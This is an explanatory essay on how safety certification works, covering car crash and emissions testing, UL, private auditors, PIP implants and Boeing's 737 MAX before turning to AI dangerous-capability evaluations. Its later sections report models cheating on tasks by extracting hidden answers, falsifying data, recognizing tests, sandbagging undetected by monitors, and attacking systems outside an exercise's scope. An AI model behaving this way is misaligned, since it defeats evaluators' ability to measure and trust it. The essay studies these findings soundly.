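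In 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if the car had clipped a tree or another vehicle. The impact misses most of the structure that absorbs energy in an ordinary frontal crash. Only 3 of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, earned a "good" or "acceptable" rating. By 2016, according to IIHS, 13 manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a "good" rating.

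Some companies had strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. In 2016, IIHS ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with "good" ratings for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a "good" rating. IIHS began rating passenger protection the next year, and companies improved that side as well.

Ratings can also predict how drivers fare in real crashes. In 2011 IIHS researchers studied crashes in which another vehicle hit the driver's side. Drivers of cars rated "good" in the institute's side test were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor". The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the car's type and weight, though people who buy safer cars may differ in other ways.

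Ratings depend on buyers caring about the results, and most people care more about their own safety than a stranger's. Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles made up 34 percent of US road deaths in 2018, up from 20 percent in 2000. NHTSA has only recently added pedestrian protection to its ratings program.

### Approval before sale in Europe

The European Union requires type approval, in which an authority must approve a sample of each car model before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer can apply in any member state. A laboratory designated by that state, and usually paid by the manufacturer, tests the sample or watches the manufacturer test it. If the authority approves the model, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the EU. The manufacturer must then give each car a certificate stating that it matches the approved type, and the authority checks that the factory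 keeps building the model the same way.

Type approval can stop an unsafe design before anyone buys it, but it would probably have missed GM's switch. GM also had to recall the Opel GT, a sports car it had sold in Europe, for the same problem.

Differences in roads, speeds and drivers make it hard to tell which system produces safer cars. In 2015 a team led by Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan compared injuries in cars built to European and American standards. The European cars protected people better in front and side crashes, and the American ones did better in rollovers. This difference probably has more to do with what each standard requires than with who checks that cars meet it.

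### The same car under two systems

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies a car's crash safety, but the EPA must issue a certificate for the car's emissions before the company can sell it.

| | US crash safety | US emissions | EU type approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests before sale | The manufacturer, by any reasonable method | The manufacturer, using EPA procedures; the EPA repeats some tests | A designated laboratory, or the manufacturer with the laboratory watching |
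| Who certifies or approves | The manufacturer | The EPA | A national authority |
| Who checks later | NHTSA | The manufacturer and the EPA | National authorities and, since 2020, the European Commission |

Volkswagen cheated on the EPA's emissions test for years. In the test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease.

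The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, discovered the problem by accident while trying to show Europeans that diesel cars in the United States were cleaner. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to drive three of these cars with portable instruments on board. On California roads in 2013, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars had passed tests in a California state laboratory.

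When regulators asked about the results, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California tested them again and found that they still polluted far too much on the road. The EPA and California then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the excess pollution. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. About 590,000 cars in the United States had the cheating software, as did about 8.5 million in the EU, where they had passed type approval.

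Approval before sale therefore failed to catch the fraud, but regulators' power to withhold approval helped them get a confession. NHTSA has no such power over a company that gives poor answers about crash safety.

The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted on the road, because the software behaved differently there. Repeating the same tests would only have produced more passes. Testers had to measure emissions in conditions the software did not recognize as a test. The EPA announced in September 2015 that it would add tests that companies could not predict, and the EU began requiring on-road emissions tests for new models in 2017. Testers face the same difficulty with any product that can recognize a test, including some AI models.

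NHTSA's commitment to published procedures could become a similar weakness. Software that controls automatic braking could, in principle, work better on a test track than in traffic, whereas a car's frame bends the same way in a laboratory and on a highway. Publishing the exact test procedures is fair to companies, but it could also help a dishonest company design software that recognizes when it is being tested.

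### Cars that drive themselves

NHTSA has no standard for how well an automated car must drive. Its existing standards cover parts such as brakes and lamps, so a company that fits its driving system to an ordinary car can certify that the car meets them and put it on the road wherever state law allows. An audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA had limited ability to set and update standards even for conventional cars.

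The existing rules mainly hold back cars without manual controls. NHTSA's test for stability control, for instance, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel. In 2016 the agency told Google that a company could not certify a car unless NHTSA had some way to verify that it complied. The 2020 notice reversed this position and let a company certify a car without a steering wheel if it had other good evidence of compliance. That makes new designs easier to sell, but leaves the agency without its usual way to check that they comply. The notice did not waive requirements for specific equipment. The brake standard called for a foot control, so a company still needed an exemption to leave out the pedal.

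In 2025 NHTSA opened its exemption program for automated vehicles, previously limited to imports, to cars built in the United States. It also reduced what companies must report about crashes involving automated driving. Mondaq's *Driving into 2026* describes plans to adapt the standards for gear shifting, defrosting, windshield wipers and lamps to cars without manual controls. These changes remove obstacles to unusual designs, but they do not set a minimum level of driving skill. In January 2025 the agency had proposed a voluntary program to evaluate and oversee automated vehicles.

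NHTSA therefore relies mostly on recalls. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because their software had let them pass stopped school buses. Waymo could update the software remotely, and such a fix can reach a whole fleet much faster than a new ignition switch can. But it may not work the first time, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported more violations after an earlier update meant to solve the problem.

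Some states can act faster because they require permits for driverless cars. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld information about the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix their software.

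## What gives a private laboratory's certificate its force?

California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road because state law required a permit. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has no such power over electrical goods, and a company can usually sell an electric heater to American households without UL's mark. Most companies pay for a safety mark anyway, because many of their customers insist on one.

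Fire insurers, also called underwriters, wanted the laboratory from the start. William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector, came to Chicago to check the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory with insurers' money.

### A space heater from sample to store

UL's standard for portable electric heaters, UL 1278, sets out how the heaters must be built and which tests they must pass. A company that wants UL's mark sends UL sample heaters and a description of the parts. Before any testing, it must also agree to let UL inspect its factory later, according to UL Solutions' *Product Submittal Process FAQ*.

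Technicians run the heater and measure how hot its surfaces get. They also simulate likely accidents, such as tipping it over or covering it with cloth, and apply a high voltage to check the insulation. If the heater passes, the engineer in charge writes a report and a detailed description of how the company built it. UL adds the model to its public directory, and the company can put the mark on its heaters.

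A passing sample doesn't prove that later heaters are safe, because the company could switch to a cheaper thermostat. UL therefore sends inspectors to the factory, usually without warning. UL (2023) tells them to pick marked products at random, compare them with the written description and check that the factory has calibrated its instruments. If something differs, the inspector writes a "variation notice", and the company must correct the problem or remove the mark.

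UL owns its mark as a trademark, so it can withdraw a company's permission to use the mark and sue counterfeiters, but it can't fine the company or order a recall.

Some marks cover only one part of a product. UL "recognizes" components such as thermostats, and a UL guide warns that recognition doesn't count as the listing that installation codes may require. A heater with a recognized thermostat could still overheat because of a bad design elsewhere.

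### Who insists on a mark?

Large retailers often refuse to stock electrical products that no outside laboratory has certified, since a fire could bring lawsuits and a recall. Insurers of commercial buildings also look for certified equipment, and one of them, Factory Mutual, has long run its own laboratory.

Building rules have a similar effect. Most American states and cities base their wiring rules on the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. The code requires many kinds of installed equipment to be "listed" by a testing organization, and the rest needs a local inspector's approval. Few inspectors can test a circuit breaker themselves, so they look for a laboratory's mark. They have less influence over a heater that someone buys and plugs in at home.

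An employer who puts that heater in an office must also follow the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, which generally requires electrical equipment at work to be certified by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory". eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* gives the conditions a laboratory must meet, which include independence from the companies that make or use the equipment. OSHA can cite an employer for using uncertified equipment but doesn't regulate the manufacturer, which seeks certification because employers need certified equipment.

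Until 1988 OSHA's rules required or implied that the certificate had to come from UL or Factory Mutual. According to an OSHA directive, other laboratories complained that this cost them business. The agency then opened the market to any laboratory it recognized. *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020), by UL's competitor Intertek, lists 19 recognized laboratories as of January 2020. OSHA recognizes each laboratory only for particular standards and sites, audits it and charges it fees. It can also revoke recognition, and ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reports that it did so with Applied Research Laboratories.

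Governments can also turn a private standard into a condition of sale. After hoverboards caught fire in many homes, the CPSC told companies in February 2016 that the boards should meet a new UL standard, and warned that it could seize or recall those that didn't. In 2023, after a series of deadly battery fires, New York City banned the sale of electric bicycles that weren't certified to a UL standard by an accredited laboratory.

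### UL's standards and its testing business

Two organizations now share the UL name. UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit, publishes the standards, which committees of manufacturers, regulators, consumer representatives and other experts vote on. UL Solutions, a for-profit company that went public in 2024, tests and certifies products.

Intertek and other laboratories can test products to UL's standards, so a company can meet UL 1278 without hiring UL Solutions. This limits UL's ability to write a standard that only its own laboratories can apply. But standard-writing and testing aren't fully separate, because the nonprofit that publishes the standards kept most of UL Solutions' stock after the 2024 sale. It benefits if UL Solutions earns more from testing.

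### When the company being tested pays

Competition among laboratories lowers prices and shortens waiting times, but it also lets a manufacturer look for a lenient laboratory. A laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. The people who would be harmed by an unsafe heater do not choose who tests it.

A well-known laboratory has reasons to resist pressure from its clients. UL's mark is valuable only while retailers and inspectors trust it, and no single heater company provides much of UL's income. A laboratory with few clients, or one that nobody outside the industry has heard of, has less reason to resist.

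An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this conflict of interest can matter. Since 1996 Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict, since the board recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could ban auditors who filed false reports.

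Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, then about $900, from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones. The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

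Late in the second year, the engineers measured pollution at plants in both groups. The results for airborne particles show how the auditors had been cheating:

| Share of particle readings | In auditors' reports | In independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Plant chose and paid the auditor: 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor: 75–100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

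Auditors under the old system seem to have invented numbers just under the limit. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more pollution at the assigned plants, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and for one common measure of water pollution it was about seven times the legal limit, so the drop was substantial. Most of it came from cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the highest 1 percent of readings are capped.

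The share of readings within the limit barely changed because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The board rarely shut plants that were slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reporting therefore reduced pollution mainly where the board was ready to act on it.

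Because the researchers introduced several changes together, they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every assigned auditor became eligible at the same time. The study also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people checking them.

The experiment shows that certifying testers and threatening to ban them can fail to prevent false results if nobody repeats their measurements. Lawmakers who want private auditors to examine AI developers face the same problem. The experiment doesn't imply that 29 percent of UL's results are false, because UL has a more valuable reputation than these auditors did.

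### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

A company can't sell a high-risk medical device in the European Union without a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organizations, usually private, that national governments have designated to assess products. They have something close to the FDA's power to keep a device off the market, but the company chooses which notified body will assess its device and pays it for the work.

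Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV reviewed the company's design documents and audited its quality system. The documents described approved medical silicone, but PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. About 300,000 women in 65 countries may have received PIP implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

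The company was insolvent by then, so many women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, asked for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the industrial silicone if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

German judges asked the EU's top court what the law required of TÜV. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a company's business records. But if it saw evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also found that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left the question of when patients could collect damages to each country's law.

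The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) observed that national courts would apply different rules on fault. In January 2017, a court in Toulon, France, ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to 20,000 women. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June. In a separate case in 2021, a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it with false documents.

TÜV failed to catch the fraud and was also a victim of it, but its methods made the deception easier. It announced its visits and relied on PIP's paperwork, so the company knew what to hide. EU rules that took effect in 2021 require notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years, and to test samples. Those rules address the weakness that PIP exploited, although manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

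### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets each safety rule, and the FAA has to find that it does. A federal advisory committee's *Final SCC Report* (2020) explains that the FAA can make this finding itself or authorize others to make it. At a large manufacturer, these are often its own employees. The FAA decides how much to delegate based on the safety risk and its confidence in the company.

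The FAA delegates partly because it lacks the staff to do everything itself. In 2019 its acting head told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know a new airplane better than any outsider, and American airlines had a very good safety record under this system.

About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's delegated program. The FAA office that oversaw them had only a few dozen people.

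In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which could make its nose pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on two flights a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly. Both planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

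#### What the FAA delegated and what it didn't know

FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* describes how the FAA and Boeing divided the certification work between 2012 and 2014. FAA engineers at first kept the assessments they considered most critical. Several later told The Seattle Times that managers had pressed them to move faster and delegate more. The FAA eventually delegated the safety assessment of MCAS too.

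Boeing's early design let MCAS move the stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees each time. During flight tests in 2016, the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS operate at lower speeds. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing didn't submit certification documents describing the stronger system. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

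The FAA had also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes to the airplane, and the company didn't flag MCAS (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's delegated staff weren't independent enough. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

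Investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation itself. An international panel concluded that the FAA had delegated too much, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, went further and described the FAA as captured by the company it regulated. But the federal advisory committee supported delegation and recommended improving it.

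The missing documents suggest that keeping the work inside the FAA would not have been enough. An FAA engineer with the old description of MCAS would have judged a weaker system than the one on the airplane. But an engineer who didn't work for Boeing might have asked more questions, and would have had less to fear from delaying a product that was already behind its Airbus rival.

#### What changed in 2020

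In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move flight controls without a pilot's command, and to report later changes. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical systems. It must also approve the individual employees who do delegated work and assign them FAA advisers. Managers who interfere with that work can face penalties.

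The law kept delegation, so these employees still depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotions. The FAA had taken back some of the work before the law passed. When it approved the redesigned MAX in November 2020, it made the findings on the design changes itself, according to HSToday. But the FAA relied on Boeing's help when it ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, and a Senate Commerce Committee staff report found that the company had inappropriately influenced those tests.

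The FAA also took over issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX airplanes in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with the agency. This gives FAA inspectors a regular chance to compare their findings with Boeing's, though Boeing knows in advance which weeks the FAA will handle.

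## Is crossing a dangerous-capability line a measurement or a judgment?

Engineers who accept the same test data on an airliner can still disagree about whether its design meets a safety rule. The same problem arises when AI developers announce whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Their findings rest on measurements, but most of the steps between a test score and a finding require judgment. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. It published much of its evidence, so outsiders can follow the claim from beginning to end.

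### From a test score to "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened [well-protected] real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

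OpenAI started with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high because the model could have read about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in by using a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

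The next step was elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise but could not offer ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that its copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. With fewer helpers or less time, it might have failed at both tasks. Under its framework, OpenAI therefore treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

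OpenAI then had to decide whether these results met the Critical threshold. One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, though a strict reader could conclude from the same evidence that it was close but had not crossed it.

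Estimating how much Astra would help a real attacker requires further assumptions. Real attackers may not have the target's source code, and they have to avoid alarms that a laboratory can leave out. They may also have months to work, and skills and tools the testers lacked.

OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, so better safeguards do not lower the model's classification, but they affect whether the company may release it. In tests with prompts meant to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). No refusal rate automatically counts as enough. An internal committee judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards met this standard and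 released the model on September 3.

| Step | Evidence for Astra | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Task results | 100% on ExploitBench; 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges | Measured, once testers agree on what counts as success |
| Elicitation | Up to 64 helpers and 41 hours for the browser | The effort is measured; whether it was enough is judged |
| What the tasks stand for | A few real targets, in place of "many hardened" systems | Judged |
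| Help to a real attacker | Inferred from the laboratory results | Mostly judged |
| Safeguards | 91.5% of cyber trick requests refused | The rate is measured; whether it is enough is judged |
| Threshold crossed | "Critical" | Judged |

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI acted on Astra's cyber abilities before it reached this finding. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. By August 18, OpenAI was saying in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, it said that Astra did meet it.

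The definition of Critical stayed the same throughout, but the claims needed different amounts of evidence. Early results that leave a real possibility of danger are enough to say "cannot rule out", while saying "meets" requires a good case that the model fits the definition. OpenAI's framework lets the company start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

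### Three scores for the same model

Even the first step can involve judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

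| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The best way to score cheating depends on what the score is for. An employer who wants work done as instructed should count it as failure. Someone worried about a model that ignores its instructions may care that it found a way around the rules, but a stolen answer is weak evidence of whether the model could have done the task itself. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

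METR, which usually counts cheating as failure, did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which covers models that can fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR needed less judgment for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it had a more usable estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). But it still considered how OpenAI had built and trained that model before calling it a low-risk improvement.

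### Test results without a finding

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no regulatory powers, comes closer to pure measurement. In one of its tests, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

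AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck.

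These results also depend on how much computing AISI allows. It gave the models up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and expects they would do better with more. For a separate set of shorter tasks, it caps models at 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that the cap understates their abilities. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

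AISI has not used these results to declare that a threshold has been crossed, and said they do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. It did conclude that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. It would not say the same of well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. So even a body that only tests has to judge how far its results apply outside the laboratory, although that judgment is not a decision about what to do with the model.

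### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, finds that the model reaches CB-1 but not CB-2.

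Testers can measure part of what these thresholds describe. In an uplift trial, some people plan a task with a model's help and others without it. Testers can't ethically let participants carry out a biological attack, so experts grade the plans by judging whether they would work. Mythos Preview also fell short of CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment, reports that no participant in its trial produced a plan that graders considered both credible and greatly improved by the model. The model also tended to propose overcomplicated designs and was poor at distinguishing workable ideas from unworkable ones. These findings are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading scientist, but they are opinions about the quality of its work.

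Anthropic reaches some findings mainly by comparing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. This comparison saves work, but any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one.

### Models that recognize tests

Some AI models recognize when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's emissions software did, and testers can sometimes see this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

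Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of bad behavior were not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere.

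AISI had a similar problem when it gave Astra hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside the exercise. When the instructions clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior. If Astra attacked only targets it recognized as simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks.

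Those tests concerned Astra's behavior. In tests of dangerous abilities, the main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without its monitors detecting it when told to try, but this does not show that Astra would do so on its own.

Test recognition therefore affects the two possible findings differently. If Astra breaks into a hardened browser and experts confirm it, it has that ability whether or not it recognized the test. If it fails, the cause could be a lack of ability, poor tools, too little time or sandbagging. So a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold usually requires more trust in the testers' methods than a finding that it has.

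### Can scientists leave values out?

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation causes a very small increase in mutations. He calculated that a direct experiment on mice, at the usual level of confidence, would need 8 billion animals. Another example was the chance of an extremely unlikely reactor accident.

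Some questions about AI models are ordinary science by this standard. For example, anyone with access to a model can repeat a test of whether it exploits a given flaw. The question of whether releasing the model would lead to a deadly attack is closer to Weinberg's examples, because such attacks are rare and nobody can stage them as an experiment.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more broadly in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough, and Rudner thought that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, somebody who declares that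 a model is below a threshold has already weighed the harm of being wrong, even without saying so.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. People may use the same claim for different purposes, and a mistake may do more harm in some uses than in others. A doctor might require more confidence that a polio vaccine contains no live virus before giving it to children than a veterinarian would before giving it to animals, so no single standard of acceptance would suit both. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a claim about that probability. Jeffrey answered that someone can have a degree of confidence in a hypothesis without accepting any further claim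 about that confidence.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed out that researchers make uncertain choices before they calculate a probability. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the chemical dioxin three times between 1978 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumors each time. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide has to choose which mistake to risk. METR faced a similar choice over cheating, and the three answers it calculated were very far apart.

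Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because if AI testers published probabilities, a government, a bank and a developer could each apply its own standard. But these probabilities would be less reliable than those for a vaccine, because there are few past cases to learn from. Suppose a test result is four times as likely from a model that has crossed a threshold as from one that has not. An expert who began with a 1 percent probability that the model had crossed it should raise that to about 4 percent, and one who began with 20 percent should raise it to 50 percent. Experts who agree about the measurement may therefore still disagree about whether to act.

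### How likely does danger have to be?

Once somebody has an estimate of the probability, a simple rule from decision theory shows when to act on it. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A false alarm means restricting a model that has not crossed it, and a miss means failing to restrict one that has. The expected cost of restricting the model is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of leaving it alone is p × C(miss). Restricting the model is the better choice if:

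p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as high | 10% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |
| 999 times as high | 0.1% |

If missing a dangerous capability could kill thousands of people, a low line is reasonable. But false alarms also have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Restrictions can also keep a model away from people who would use it to find and fix flaws.

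Under this rule, it also matters who decides. Suppose a miss does society 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. A developer might bear all the harm of a false alarm, through lost sales, but only a tenth of the harm of a miss, because most of the victims would be other people. For the developer, a miss is then only 9.9 times as harmful as a false alarm, so it would set its line at about 9 percent instead of 1 percent. If the probability is 5 percent, a developer that considers only its own losses would release the model and a government would want to restrict it, even if they trust the same tests.

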